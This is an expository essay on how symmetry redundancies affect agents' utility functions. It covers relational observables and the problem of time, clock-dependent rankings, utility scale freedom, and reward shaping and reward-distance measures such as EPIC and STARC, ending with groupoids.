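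Gomes (2026), in *Making Symmetry Explicit*, argues that physicists can often ignore a symmetry while they work with a single model, but must deal with it explicitly when they superpose models or join regions. An agent choosing between outcomes also compares models. Unless its utility is invariant under the symmetry, it needs a way to choose which descriptions of the outcomes to compare.

Singer suggests combining local rules using weights that vary smoothly over the quotient and add up to 1 everywhere. Each rule's weight falls to zero where the rule stops working. This correctly averages an invariant quantity, because the quantity has the same value under every rule and the weights only set each rule's share of the average. Singer cautions that the method would be useful only if one could explicitly specify the regions where each rule works.

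If the utility isn't invariant, the weights affect the result. Suppose the rod is at 120 degrees, where rule 1 gives 0.5 and rule 2 gives −0.5. The combined utility is −0.25 if rule 1 has a weight of 1/4 there, and 0.25 if it has a weight of 3/4. The north–south position has a utility of 0 either way, so the agent prefers north–south with the first set of weights and 120 degrees with the second.

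## Utilities over change when time itself is redundant, from 1967

An agent may have preferences about change, such as wanting a particle to end up further to the right than it started, or wanting something good to happen sooner. But in general relativity, the time coordinate is part of the redundancy. Under the usual rule for constraints, every invariant quantity is constant in time, so a utility over change seems to have nothing to depend on.

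### How the energy function becomes a constraint

A free particle of mass m moves on a line. We normally describe its position x as a function of time t. We can instead treat t as a second variable, the reading of a clock, and let both x and t depend on a label λ that only numbers the stages of the history. If ẋ and ṫ are the rates of change with respect to λ, the velocity is ẋ/ṫ and the Lagrangian becomes mẋ²/(2ṫ).

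This theory is reparametrization invariant, which means its laws keep the same form if we relabel the stages in any way that preserves their order. For example, if we halve every label λ, then ẋ, ṫ and the Lagrangian all double, but the range of λ halves, so the integral of the Lagrangian stays the same.

The momenta are p = mẋ/ṫ and p_t = −mẋ²/(2ṫ²). The second is equal to −p²/2m, so every possible motion satisfies

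C = p_t + p²/2m = 0.

The energy function for evolution in λ is pẋ + p_tṫ minus the Lagrangian, and substituting the momenta gives zero. Barbour and Foster (2008), in *Constraints and gauge transformations*, point out that this happens whenever the Lagrangian scales in proportion to the velocities. All the motion then comes from the constraint C, and a quantity g changes at the rate N[g, C], where N is an arbitrary function of λ that sets how fast we run through the history.

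If every first-class constraint generates a redundancy, then all the states that C connects describe one situation. But C connects the particle's state at noon to its state at one o'clock, so an admissible utility would have to assign them the same value. Barbour and Foster quote Henneaux and Teitelboim, who conclude in a standard textbook that "the motion is just the unfolding of a gauge transformation". This conclusion is the core of what physicists call the problem of time.

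General relativity has a constraint of this kind at every point of space. *Time Remains* (Gryb and Thébault, 2014) compares spacetime to a loaf of bread that can be sliced in many ways. Each slice is a moment of time, and the constraints generate the change from one slice to the next. In 1967 Bryce DeWitt published the quantum version, now called the Wheeler–DeWitt equation. In this equation, the constraint gives zero when it acts on the quantum state of space, and there is no external time. The same difficulty arises for the free particle, in a form we can solve.

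### The position when the clock shows τ

Let τ be a fixed number, and define

X(τ) = x + (p/m)(τ − t).

The Poisson bracket now includes terms for t and p_t as well as for x and p. Since C doesn't contain x or t, only two terms remain:

[X(τ), C] = (∂X/∂x)(∂C/∂p) + (∂X/∂t)(∂C/∂p_t) = p/m − p/m = 0.

So X(τ) is invariant. It equals x when t = τ, so it is the particle's position when the clock shows τ, and we can calculate it from the state at any stage. If m = 1, p = 2 and x = 3 when t = 0, then X(10) = 3 + 2·10 = 23. By t = 5 the particle has reached 13, and X(10) = 13 + 2·5 = 23 again. Quantities like this are called relational observables. The formula is simple because the clock advances steadily. According to *Rethinking Symmetry Principles and Partial Observables With Reference Frames* (2024), the general construction is an infinite series that has a closed form only in favourable cases.

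Kuchař, in *Canonical Quantum Gravity* (1993), analyses the same model and shows that every invariant is a function of p and X(0). These two numbers determine the particle's whole history, so each orbit is a history, and the admissible utilities are the functions of histories. These include utilities over change, such as the distance the particle travels between clock readings 0 and 10, X(10) − X(0) = 10p/m. This distance is constant only in the sense that every stage of one history gives the same number. It differs from one history to another, so an agent can use it to choose between them. *Revisiting observables in generally covariant theories* (2009) similarly concludes that the paradox of frozen observables never existed in classical physics.

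An agent that wants the particle to be far to the right when the clock shows 10 can use the utility X(10). If it cares about every whole-number reading from 0 onwards, but less about later ones, it can use the discounted sum

U = X(0) + γX(1) + γ²X(2) + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

Each term is invariant, so U is too. Since X(n) = X(0) + np/m, the sum is X(0)/(1 − γ) + (p/m)γ/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.9 this is 10X(0) + 90p/m, so the agent would accept a starting point up to 9 units further left for one more unit of velocity.

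The discounting has to start from a fixed clock reading. If the agent discounted from the present reading t, the weight of reading n would be γ^(n−t) and the sum would be γ^(−t)·U, which isn't invariant. Describing one option at t = 0 and another at t = 10 would then multiply the second utility by about 2.9, which could reverse the agent's choice.

### Measuring what the utility depends on

The agent also has to find out what X(τ) is. Carlo Rovelli's *Partial observables* (2002) addresses this by distinguishing partial observables, which we have a procedure for measuring, from complete observables, whose values the theory predicts. For example, astronomers can predict that Venus will be 12 degrees above the horizon when the Sun is 5 degrees above it. Each angle alone is a partial observable, and the angle of Venus at a stated angle of the Sun is a complete one. In the particle model, x and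 t are partial observables and X(τ) is complete. The agent can therefore measure x and t, but its utility has to be a function of complete observables.

Kuchař objects that someone who uses X(τ) must be able to tell when the clock shows τ, and the reading t is not invariant. If we could observe only constants of the motion, we could never observe any change. Kuchař therefore requires observables to be invariant under rearrangements of the points of space, but doesn't require them to commute with the energy constraint. The volume of space then counts as an observable even though it changes. *In Search of Cosmic Time* (2024) reports that Thomas Thiemann holds, contrary to Rovelli, that partial observables can't be measured and that even the pointer of a clock is a complete observable.

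Kuchař's other objection is that invariants are often hard to calculate or don't exist. If the agent's measurement of the velocity is wrong by 0.01, the estimate it makes of X(0) at t = 1000 is wrong by 10. An agent that plans ahead faces this kind of difficulty anyway. The lack of invariants is a more serious problem. For a lopsided top spinning in gravity with a fixed energy, a count of variables suggests four independent invariants, but there is only one, the angular momentum about the vertical. A well-behaved admissible utility over the top's motion could then depend only on that angular momentum, much as no continuous utility could distinguish the endless paths on the doughnut. Kuchař knew of no invariant for general relativity and thought it possible that none exist.

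### Whether the constraint generates real change

Barbour and Foster argue that the usual rule doesn't apply to constraints like C. Dirac's argument for the rule is that if the initial state determines the future, two evolutions that start from the same state and last for the same time must end in the same physical situation, even if their values of v differ.

This argument assumes a time that is the same in both evolutions, but the reparametrized particle has no such time. If λ runs from 0 to 1, the clock advances by 1 when N = 1 and by 2 when N = 2. The two final states are an earlier and a later stage of one history, not two descriptions of the same moment. Barbour and Foster conclude that C generates real change and that only the λ label of each stage is redundant.

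*A Shape Dynamics Tutorial* (2014) applies Barbour and Foster's argument to two particles on a line. Suppose the energy function is zero and the only constraint is p1 + p2 = 0. Both particles then move at the same arbitrary rate, and the tutorial treats this as physical change because the state moves along its trajectory. But the distance d between the particles never changes, so someone who believes only d is real would say nothing happens. Barbour and Foster likewise assume that different configurations represent different states. Their argument removes Dirac's reason for treating the motion as redundant, but it doesn't prove that the motion is real.

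*Quantum geometrodynamics* (2008) extends their conclusion to gravity. Barbour and Foster were more cautious because cutting spacetime into different slices, unlike relabelling the same slices, changes the sequence of states. They speculated that the constraint of general relativity generates some redundancy but more real change.

Gryb and Thébault defend a view on which the order of events is absolute but durations are relative. They argue that time disappears from quantum gravity because physicists usually misclassify evolution as redundant. They compare this to wrongly classifying shifts in an isolated system's position as redundant. Its total momentum must then be zero, and the quantum theory can no longer describe it as moving relative to anything else.

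Gryb later separated the two kinds of transformation by working with velocities instead of momenta. Multiplying ẋ and ṫ by the same factor only changes how fast we run through the labels, and the equations of motion leave this factor undetermined. Moving a state along its history is a different transformation, and the equations determine the resulting state. On this account, a utility may depend on x, t and the velocity ẋ/ṫ, but not on ẋ alone.

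If change is real in this sense, an agent can assign values directly to momentary states. But it still has to combine them into a value for a whole history, and if it adds them up over λ, the total depends on how the history is labelled. Suppose a lit lamp is worth 1 per unit of λ. If the lamp is lit from λ = 0 to λ = 1, the total is 1, but relabelling the same period as λ = 0 to λ = 5 makes it 5. Multiplying the value by ṫ before integrating removes this dependence, because the result is an integral over clock readings. Whichever side is right about the constraint, an agent needs a clock if it cares about durations, though not if it cares only about the order of events.

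### Conditional probabilities

In the 1980s, Don Page and William Wootters proposed recovering time in quantum theory from correlations inside a state that doesn't change as a whole. We then ask how probable a result is, given that a clock shows τ.

For example, suppose a clock reads 0 or 1, a lamp is off or on, and the total quantum state is an equal superposition of "clock 0, lamp off" and "clock 1, lamp on". A step that switches both the clock and the lamp leaves the total state unchanged. But the lamp is certainly off given that the clock reads 0, and certainly on given that it reads 1. If a lit lamp is worth 1, the expected utility is 0 at the first reading and 1 at the second. Without conditioning on the clock reading, the expected utility is 1/2, and the agent cannot express a wish for the lamp to turn on.

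*Relating approaches to interacting quantum clocks and systems* (2026) gives a single framework for three approaches to clocks that interact with the systems they time. In each approach, the ordinary Schrödinger equation, which governs how a quantum state changes in time, reappears relative to a chosen clock. The framework doesn't determine which clock an agent should choose.

### Different clocks, different rankings

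*Evolving Constants of Motion* (Anderson, 1995) notes that relational observables don't settle this choice either. We can see how the choice affects a utility by adding a second free particle, which has velocity w and passes the point 0 when t = 0, and using its position as a clock. When the second particle reaches the point σ, the first, with velocity v, is at X(0) + vσ/w. This position is also invariant, and with γ = 0.9 its discounted sum over σ = 0, 1, 2 and so on is 10X(0) + 90v/w.

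Suppose X(0) is zero in two options, A and B. In A the velocities are v = 2 and w = 4, and in B both are 1. With the original clock, A has a utility of 180 and B has 90. With the particle as the clock, A has 45 and B has 90. Both utilities are invariant, but they rank the options in opposite orders.

A utility avoids the problem if it depends only on quantities that are the same at every reading of every clock, such as the momentum p or whether the first particle ever reaches a detector. But if the agent cares how soon the detector responds, it must discount by some clock, and its choice can depend on which one. Suppose option A produces a payoff of 1 when t = 4, and option B a payoff of 2 when t = 10. With a discount factor of 0.9 per unit of t, these are worth 0.66 and 0.70, so the agent chooses B. If the second particle moves at speed 1 in A and speed 2 in B, it is at positions 4 and 20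 when the payoffs arrive. Discounted by that position instead of t, they are worth 0.66 and 0.24, so the agent chooses A.

If the second particle moved at speed 2 in both options, the agent could reproduce the original discounting with a discount factor of √0.9, about 0.95, per unit of the particle's position. But its speed differs between the options, so no single factor works for both.

Barbour and Foster describe one clock with a better claim than most. For particles of unit mass with total energy E and potential energy V, they define the time between two nearby configurations as

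δt = √(sum of squared displacements / 2(E − V)).

If E − V = 2 and one particle moves 6 units while the rest stay still, the elapsed time is 6/√4 = 3. Newton's laws take their usual form when written in terms of this time, so the choice isn't arbitrary. But it depends on the motion of every particle in the model, so it would make the value of a nearby payoff depend on distant events, like the centre-of-mass rule.

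General relativity makes the choice of clock harder. Rovelli's example is a clock on a navigation satellite and an equally accurate one on the ground. The theory predicts how their readings correspond, but neither reading is the independent variable. The ground clock shows "our" time, and the satellite clock provides an accepted standard. An agent could reasonably discount by whichever clock it carries, but that would be a decision about its values.

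### Changing clocks

*(Quantum) reference frames, relational observables, gauge reduction and physical interpretation* (Thiemann, 2026) treats a choice of clocks and other reference fields as a gauge fixing and derives a general formula for changing from one choice to another. Thiemann shows that two such choices generally give drastically different Hamiltonians, the functions that generate evolution relative to each choice, and argues that this involves no loss of gauge invariance.

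The free particle shows how this can happen. With t as the clock, the Hamiltonian is the energy E = p²/2m. If the particle moves to the right, we can instead use x as the clock and describe how t changes with x. Solving C = 0 for p then gives the generator, which is the momentum √(2mE), apart from its sign. Both quantities are invariant, but an agent told to maximise "the Hamiltonian" would treat risk differently depending on its clock. Suppose m = 1 and the agent must choose between a certain energy of 3 and an even chance of 0 or 8. The gamble has the higher expected value with t as the clock (4 against 3), but the certain option does with x as the clock (about 2.4 against 2, ignoring the sign).

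Uncertainty also depends on which clock is used. A clock always reads τ when that same clock shows τ, so its reading can't fluctuate relative to itself, though it can relative to a second clock. An agent that wanted to reduce the quantum fluctuations of some field would therefore find none to reduce if it used that field as its clock.

*Deformation Quantization of Schutz Quantum Cosmology* (2026) constructs relational observables for a model universe in which a fluid serves as the clock. It notes that a different clock would generally give a different Hamiltonian, and that how to choose among clocks remains an open problem. *Time and causality in quantum gravity* (2026) states that relational observables are generally nonlocal, even when the clock is a local field.

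### Clocks that repeat or turn back

A clock that repeats its readings causes a different problem. Suppose a particle starts at 0 and moves 2 units an hour, and the clock has a 12-hour face. The particle is at 6 the first time the clock shows 3, and at 30 the second time. If we calculate X(3) from the current position, velocity and clock reading, we get 6 throughout the first cycle and 30 throughout the second. *Relational Dynamics with Periodic Clocks* (2024) shows that such observables are generally invariant only within a cycle and jump when the clock completes one. The exceptions are quantities that repeat with the same period as the clock.

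Other clocks turn back, so they can show the same reading more than once. If we throw a ball upwards at 20 metres per second, and gravity slows it by 10 metres per second every second, its height after t seconds is 20t − 5t² metres. Used as a clock, the ball shows 15 after one second and again after three. A particle that starts at 0 and moves at 2 metres per second is at 2 metres the first time and at 6 the second, so "the position when the clock shows 15" has two values. When a reading of one clock corresponds to several readings of another, Rovelli takes the highest. This makes the observable single-valued, but an agent that used the lowest could rank its options differently.

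The ball never rises above 20 metres, so the clock never shows 21 and the particle has no position at that reading. An agent whose utility refers to that reading needs a rule for histories in which it never occurs. Suppose the rule assigns all of them the same utility. If we throw the ball just hard enough to reach 21 metres, the agent's utility is the particle's position at that moment. If we throw it slightly less hard, the utility jumps to the fixed value. No fixed value can prevent this jump in every case, because the particle's position when the ball reaches its highest point depends on how fast the particle is moving.

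## Redundancy in utility and reward functions themselves, from 1944

A utility function describes an agent's preferences, and different functions can describe the same preferences. This redundancy is in the utility function, whereas in all the earlier examples it was in the model of the world. The transformations now change only the utility function, so an orbit is a set of utility functions that all lead to the same choices.

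### The zero and the unit of utility

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, there is a utility function U whose expected value ranks the gambles as the agent does. They also showed that the functions that give this ranking are exactly those of the form αU + β, where α and β are constants and α is positive.

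Suppose U and V both represent the agent's preferences, and let b be the best outcome and w the worst. For any outcome x, there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between x for certain and a gamble that gives b with probability p and w otherwise. So U(x) = pU(b) + (1 − p)U(w), and the same equation holds for V. Therefore

(U(x) − U(w)) / (U(b) − U(w)) = p = (V(x) − V(w)) / (V(b) − V(w)),

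and solving for V(x) gives αU(x) + β, with the same α and β for every x.

For example, suppose an agent likes coffee best and water least, and is indifferent between tea and a 70 percent chance of coffee with water otherwise. If water has utility 0 and coffee has utility 1, tea has utility 0.7. If water has utility 10 and coffee has utility 30, tea has utility 24. Tea is 70 percent of the way from water to coffee on both scales, but coffee has three times the utility of water only on the second.

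Giving the worst outcome w utility 0 and the best outcome b utility 1 is a gauge fixing. The choice of gauge is harmless here, unlike for U = x1. The rule fails only for an agent that is indifferent to everything, since b and w then have the same utility. The quotient also fails to separate that agent's orbit from the others, because dividing any utility by larger and larger numbers brings it as close as we like to a constant without changing how it ranks outcomes.

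### A separate scale for each household

In *Time and symmetry in models of economic markets*, Smolin (2009) finds redundancies of this kind in the Arrow–Debreu model, the standard mathematical model of a market in equilibrium. Multiplying all prices by the same number only changes the unit of currency. Economists remove this freedom by making the prices add up to 1, which Smolin calls a gauge fixing. Another redundancy is that we can multiply each household's utility by a positive number. Smolin calls this a local gauge invariance because every household can have its own factor, much as λ can vary from place to place in electromagnetism.

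Total utility is not invariant under these separate changes of scale. Suppose policy X gives two households utilities of 3 and 1, and policy Y gives them 1 and 2. X has the higher total, by 4 to 3, but if we triple the second household's utilities, Y has the higher total, by 7 to 6. The product of the two utilities favours X on both scales, by 3 to 2 and by 9 to 6. But von Neumann and Morgenstern also allow us to add constants, and adding 10 to the first household's utilities makes the products 13 and 22, which favours Y. (Measuring each household's utility from its present position would make the ranking by products invariant again.)

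Smolin also states that all increasing transformations of a household's utility are allowed, which is a much larger group. That is right if the household only ranks outcomes that are certain. If it also ranks gambles, the larger group treats different preferences as the same. With utilities 0, 6 and 10, the household prefers a certain 6 to an even chance of 0 or 10, whose expected utility is 5. Squaring the utilities keeps the order of the three outcomes, but the household now prefers the gamble, because its expected utility is 50 and the certain outcome's is 36.

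### Rewards that cancel over time

Reinforcement learning trains an agent with a reward function R(s, a, s′), which assigns a number to each move from a state s to a state s′ by an action a. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policies have the highest expected return.

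In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential shaping, which changes the rewards without changing the best policies:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here the potential Φ is any bounded function of the state. Engineers use such terms to speed up learning, for example by rewarding progress towards a goal.

At step t, the new term adds γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ) to the return. The next step subtracts γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁), so after T steps the terms sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). As T grows, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero, because Φ is bounded and γ is less than 1. The return from a starting state s₀ therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

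Suppose a world has two states, A and B, and the agent can stay or move at every step. The original reward is zero everywhere, so the agent has no preferences. With γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10, the shaped rewards are:

| Move | Shaped reward |
|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 |
| A to B | 0.9·10 − 0 = 9 |
| Stay in B | 0.9·10 − 10 = −1 |
| B to A | 0.9·0 − 10 = −10 |

If the agent enters B and then leaves, it gets 9 + 0.9·(−10) = 0. If it enters B and stays forever, it gets 9 − (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 9 − 9 = 0. Every infinite path from A has a return of 0, and every infinite path from B has a return of −10. The agent is therefore as indifferent as before, although someone who read the table literally would think that it wanted to be in B, or at least enjoyed arriving there.

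The cancellation needs the whole infinite path. If the world ended after one step, entering B would be worth 9 and staying in A would be worth 0. The cancellation also needs a bounded potential. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, describe a walker who starts at 0 on the integers and must keep moving away from it, either right or left. Suppose each step right earns 1 and each step left earns 0. A potential that grows without limit to the right can produce these rewards. With γ = 0.9, going right is then worth 10 and going left is worth 0, so adding these rewards would make an indifferent agent prefer going right.

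### Shaping as a gradient

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if we know nothing about how actions lead to new states, potential shaping is the only term we can add to every reward function without changing the best policies. Jenner and colleagues show that it often remains the only one when we know some moves are impossible, as in a grid where an agent can step only to neighbouring squares. Their proof requires that, whenever two different states can follow a given state, the agent could have separate actions that lead to them.

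They treat γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as a discounted version of the gradient dλ that we can add to an electromagnetic potential A. Like the integral of dλ along a path, the total shaping reward depends only on the ends of the path and, because of the discounting, on the number of steps. Adding it therefore doesn't change the difference in return between two infinite paths with the same start, just as adding dλ doesn't change the integral of A around a loop. The analogy extends to holes, because a reward function can give equal returns to every pair of two-step paths with the same start and end and still not be pure shaping if the network of possible moves contains too few such pairs.

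Jenner and colleagues compare shaping to adding the rate of change of some function to the Lagrangian in physics, which leaves the equations of motion the same. They note that the analogy is imperfect because their setting is stochastic and uses discrete time steps.

Jenner and colleagues define a divergence to choose one reward function from each orbit. In the simplest case, the divergence at a state is the sum of the rewards on all moves out of it, minus γ times the sum of the rewards on all moves into it. Each orbit contains exactly one reward function whose divergence is zero at every state. That function also has the smallest sum of squared rewards in its orbit, just as the Coulomb potential was the smallest in its own orbit.

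For the shaped rewards in the table, the representative is zero everywhere, which correctly describes an indifferent agent. But a representative can be hard to interpret. Suppose instead that the agent likes B, and the reward is 1 for staying in B and 0 for every other move. The representative then gives about 0.75 for staying in B, −0.25 for staying in A, −0.22 for moving from A to B and −0.28 for moving back. These numbers lead to the same choices as the original ones, even though the −0.25 seems to show that the agent dislikes staying in A. They also depend on how much weight each move has in the sum of squares. Jenner and colleagues leave the weights explicit because, when the states form a continuum, even "equal weights" depends on the coordinates.

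### Measuring the distance between reward functions

If every reward function in an orbit leads to the same choices, an agent doesn't need a standard representative. People need one when they compare reward functions, for example to check whether a learned reward is close to the intended one. The ordinary distance between the shaped rewards in the table and the zero reward is 13.5 (the square root of 0 + 81 + 100 + 1), though both describe the same agent. Conversely, a very small reward function is close to its negative, which represents the opposite preferences.

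In 2020 Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that first removes the shaping. If we ignore actions and count all states equally, EPIC replaces R(s, s′) with

R(s, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM,

where m(s) is the mean reward for moves out of s and M is the mean over all moves. In the table, m(A) = 4.5, m(B) = −5.5 and M = −0.5. The move from A to B gets 9 − 4.95 − 4.5 + 0.45 = 0, and so do the other three. EPIC then measures how strongly two of these standardized reward functions correlate, which also removes differences of scale.

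The averages include rewards for impossible moves, and those rewards may be arbitrary. In 2022 Blake Wulfe and colleagues proposed DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which uses the probabilities of moving between states to focus on moves that are closer to being possible.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that knowing these probabilities creates a further redundancy. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 are equivalent to rewards of 2 and 2. This equivalence depends on the environment. If the first state instead has a probability of 75 percent, the two pairs are no longer equivalent, because their expected rewards are 3 and 2. Two reward functions rank all policies alike in a given environment exactly when they differ only by shaping, a change of scale and redistributions of reward among possible next states that preserve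 the expected reward.

STARC distances remove the shaping and the redistributions, divide by the size of what is left, and measure the remaining difference. One way to remove them is to subtract the value of each state under a fixed policy, such as acting at random. Different policies give different representatives, but Skalse and colleagues prove that the choice of policy changes the distances by at most a constant factor. They also prove that a STARC distance is small if and only if optimizing one reward can do little harm as measured by the other, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, which EPIC doesn't guarantee.

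In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, they compared each distance with the loss from optimizing the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same measure of size. Part of STARC's advantage over EPIC comes from information about the environment, which EPIC deliberately does not use. Changing the measure of size raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, and a different change lowered EPIC's to 0.052.

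These methods remove shaping exactly only if their averages are exact. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues used samples to estimate the distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of it. The distance should have been 0 but came out at about 0.90, compared with 1.71 between the reward and its negative. The estimates ranked the two pairs correctly, but noise had inflated the distances.

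### When most moves are missing from the data

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, study what happens when the data contain only a few of the possible moves. The usual estimate of EPIC divides each sum of rewards by the number of moves the sum should include, so a missing move counts as a reward of zero. In the two-state world, if the data omit the move from B to A, m(B) becomes −0.5 and M becomes 2. The standardized reward for moving from A to B is then 2.25 instead of 0, so some of the shaping remains.

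In a test with eight states, they shaped a constant reward at random 1,000 times and standardized the same move each time. With complete data, EPIC always gave the same value. The standard deviation of that value rose to 2.84 when about a third of the moves were missing and to 7.36 when 77 percent were missing.

Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), averages over the states that follow each state in the data, and adds more averages so that the leftover potentials cancel. When moves are missing only from these extra terms, SRRD's worst-case error from shaping is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's.

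They tested the distances on a 20 by 20 grid and on a simulation of a ball avoiding obstacles. In each, they generated a reward function and a shaped copy, so the correct distance was 0. They sampled moves from both using 1 to 2,000 runs of a random policy. On average over 200 trials, SRRD approached 0 with less data than the other methods. When the agent could move only to neighbouring positions, the data never covered more than 10 percent of all conceivable moves, and EPIC did almost as badly as a comparison that ignored shaping.

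A second experiment tried to identify which agent had produced a reward function by using the distances to find the most similar labelled examples. It covered seven settings, including computer games and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. In a simulated drone battle with hand-written rewards, accuracy was 73.9 percent with SRRD, 67.2 percent with EPIC and 67.1 percent with no attempt to remove shaping. The advantage was usually smaller for rewards that algorithms had inferred from behaviour. Nyanhongo and colleagues suggest that these rewards also differ in ways that none of the methods would remove, because the differences are not potential shaping.

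### What behaviour and comparisons can identify

The same redundancy arises when inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) consider agents that usually choose good actions but sometimes choose worse ones, with a known parameter β that sets how random they are. They prove that behaviour in one environment determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward for moves that have probability zero. This extends earlier results for finite sets of states and actions to continuous ones. They then take the quotient, where each orbit of reward functions corresponds to exactly one policy.

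Each orbit contains a reward function that is β times the logarithm of the probability of each action. Suppose β = 1 and an agent at a fork goes left 80 percent of the time. A reward of ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for going left and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for going right reproduces this behaviour even if the agent gives no weight to what happens later. But the agent might instead want to reach a town at the end of the left road. Observing it on the original roads can't show which reward it has, but if someone swapped the destinations, an agent that wanted to reach the town would mostly go right, while an agent with the logarithmic reward would still mostly go left.

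The scale of the reward is fixed in this case because β is known. Doubling both rewards would make the agent go left about 94 percent of the time.

The freedom of scale returns if the amount of randomness is also unknown. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) models how people compare a language model's responses. Each response has a utility that varies around a mean r with standard deviation s, and the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 depends only on (r1 − r2)/√(s1² + s2²). Adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, leaves all these probabilities unchanged, which is the same freedom von Neumann and Morgenstern found.

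Fang and colleagues remove this redundancy by also asking whether each response exceeds a low and a high threshold of quality. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response exceeds them with probabilities of 84 and 50 percent, its mean and standard deviation must both be about 1. These labels would determine the mean and standard deviation of every response even without any comparisons, whereas fixing a scale takes only two numbers for the whole model. In the experiments, the labels came from another reward model or from language models acting as judges, so errors in these labels could change the preferences as well as their units.

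### Gauge theories of economics and morality

In the 1990s Pia Malaney and Eric Weinstein proposed using gauge theory to measure the cost of living when both prices and the goods people buy change. According to Smolin, their index grows at the rate at which price changes add to the cost of the current basket, divided by the basket's total cost. Exchanging goods of equal value doesn't affect the index.

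The index can depend on the route that prices and holdings take, like a holonomy. Suppose a coconut and a plank both cost 1, and a household holds one coconut. The price of coconuts doubles, so the index doubles. The household exchanges its coconut for two planks, the price of coconuts falls back to 1, and the household exchanges the planks for two coconuts. Prices are back at their starting values, but the index is 2. Smolin hopes that invariants of this kind, which measure the profit from a cycle of trades, could explain how markets approach equilibrium, where such profits vanish.

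Malaney and Weinstein presented a more elaborate version in 2021, in which the redundancy is any smooth, increasing relabelling of utility. Nguyen (2021), in *A Response to Economics as Gauge Theory*, illustrates it with a household whose utility is the number of coconuts times the number of planks. Doubling this utility changes no preference between baskets. We can define a utility that doesn't depend on the labels by assigning each basket the cost of the cheapest equally good basket. For example, if coconuts and planks cost 1 each, the cheapest basket as good as one coconut and four planks is two of each, which costs 4, so the utility of one coconut and four planks is 4.

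But this is just the minimum cost of reaching a given level of satisfaction, which economists can define without gauge theory. Nguyen has worked on gauge theory but has no training in economics. Nguyen finds that one of Malaney and Weinstein's results is a tautology, that one conjecture seems false as stated, and that another is true for simple mathematical reasons but doesn't help calculate inflation. Nguyen accepts that the relabelling is a redundancy, but objects that the elaborate mathematics adds nothing useful to the economics.

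Diacoumis's "moral gauge theory" (2025) extends the language of gauge theory to ethics but doesn't specify the symmetry group. If the group exchanges people, a moral view can rank outcomes by total welfare but can't favour anyone by name. The reverse holds if the group rescales each person's welfare separately, as Smolin does for households.

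## Keeping track of how descriptions are the same: groupoids and categories

A quotient records that two descriptions represent the same situation, but not how they match. Two earlier problems depended on this missing information. The tip of the cone is special because its stabiliser is larger, and joining two arcs into a ring requires knowing how their descriptions match.

Baez and Dolan (2000), in *From Finite Sets to Feynman Diagrams*, illustrate the loss with a parable about shepherds. Shepherds first checked whether two herds were the same size by pairing each sheep in one with a sheep in the other. Then one of them invented counting, which made the pairing unnecessary. But three sheep can be paired with three others in six ways, and the number 3 doesn't show which one a shepherd used.

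### The groupoid of a redundancy

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from x to y and an arrow from y to z combine into an arrow from x to z, and when three arrows follow one another, it doesn't matter whether we combine the first two or the last two first. Every object has an identity arrow to itself, and combining it with another arrow leaves that arrow unchanged. For the shepherds, the objects are herds and the arrows are pairings. An arrow is an isomorphism if some arrow undoes it, and a groupoid is a category in which every arrow is an isomorphism.

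Any group that acts on a set of descriptions gives a groupoid. Following *Higher categorical aspects of Hall Algebras* (2015), we take the descriptions as objects and the transformations that turn x into y as the arrows from x to y. Suppose a necklace has two beads, each black or white, and we write down the left bead first. A half-turn swaps the beads without changing the necklace. It turns BW into WB and leaves BB and WW as they are, so the four descriptions form three classes.

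The groupoid has eight arrows, two starting from each description. From BW, the arrow for doing nothing goes back to BW and the arrow for the half-turn goes to WB. From BB, both arrows go back to BB. The arrows from a description to itself form its stabiliser, so the groupoid shows that BB is symmetrical and BW is not. The quotient has three points but doesn't record which of them come from symmetrical descriptions.

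For two particles on a line, exactly one shift connects any two descriptions with the same separation, so the groupoid adds no information to the quotient. For the particle with no angular momentum, the groupoid adds information only at the tip of the cone, where every rotation is an arrow from the state to itself.

### When a functor forgets something

A functor maps the objects and arrows of one category to objects and arrows of another, preserving identities and combinations. John Baez, Toby Bartels and James Dolan proposed in 2004 that we can tell what a functor forgets by checking three conditions.

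| Condition | What the functor forgets if the condition fails | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Full: every arrow between the images of two objects comes from an arrow between the objects | Structure | From gloves sorted into left and right to gloves sorted into two unnamed kinds |
| Essentially surjective: every object in the second category is isomorphic to the image of some object in the first | Properties | From groups in which order doesn't matter to all groups |
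| Faithful: different arrows between the same two objects stay different | Stuff | From the necklace groupoid to its three classes |

The glove example is Neil Dewar's, and Bradley and Weatherall analyse it with a functor. Two left gloves and one right glove are not isomorphic to one left and two right. But if we record only which gloves are of the same kind, both collections become two gloves of one kind and one of another, and an arrow that didn't exist before connects them. In the necklace example, both arrows from BB to itself become the identity arrow of one point.

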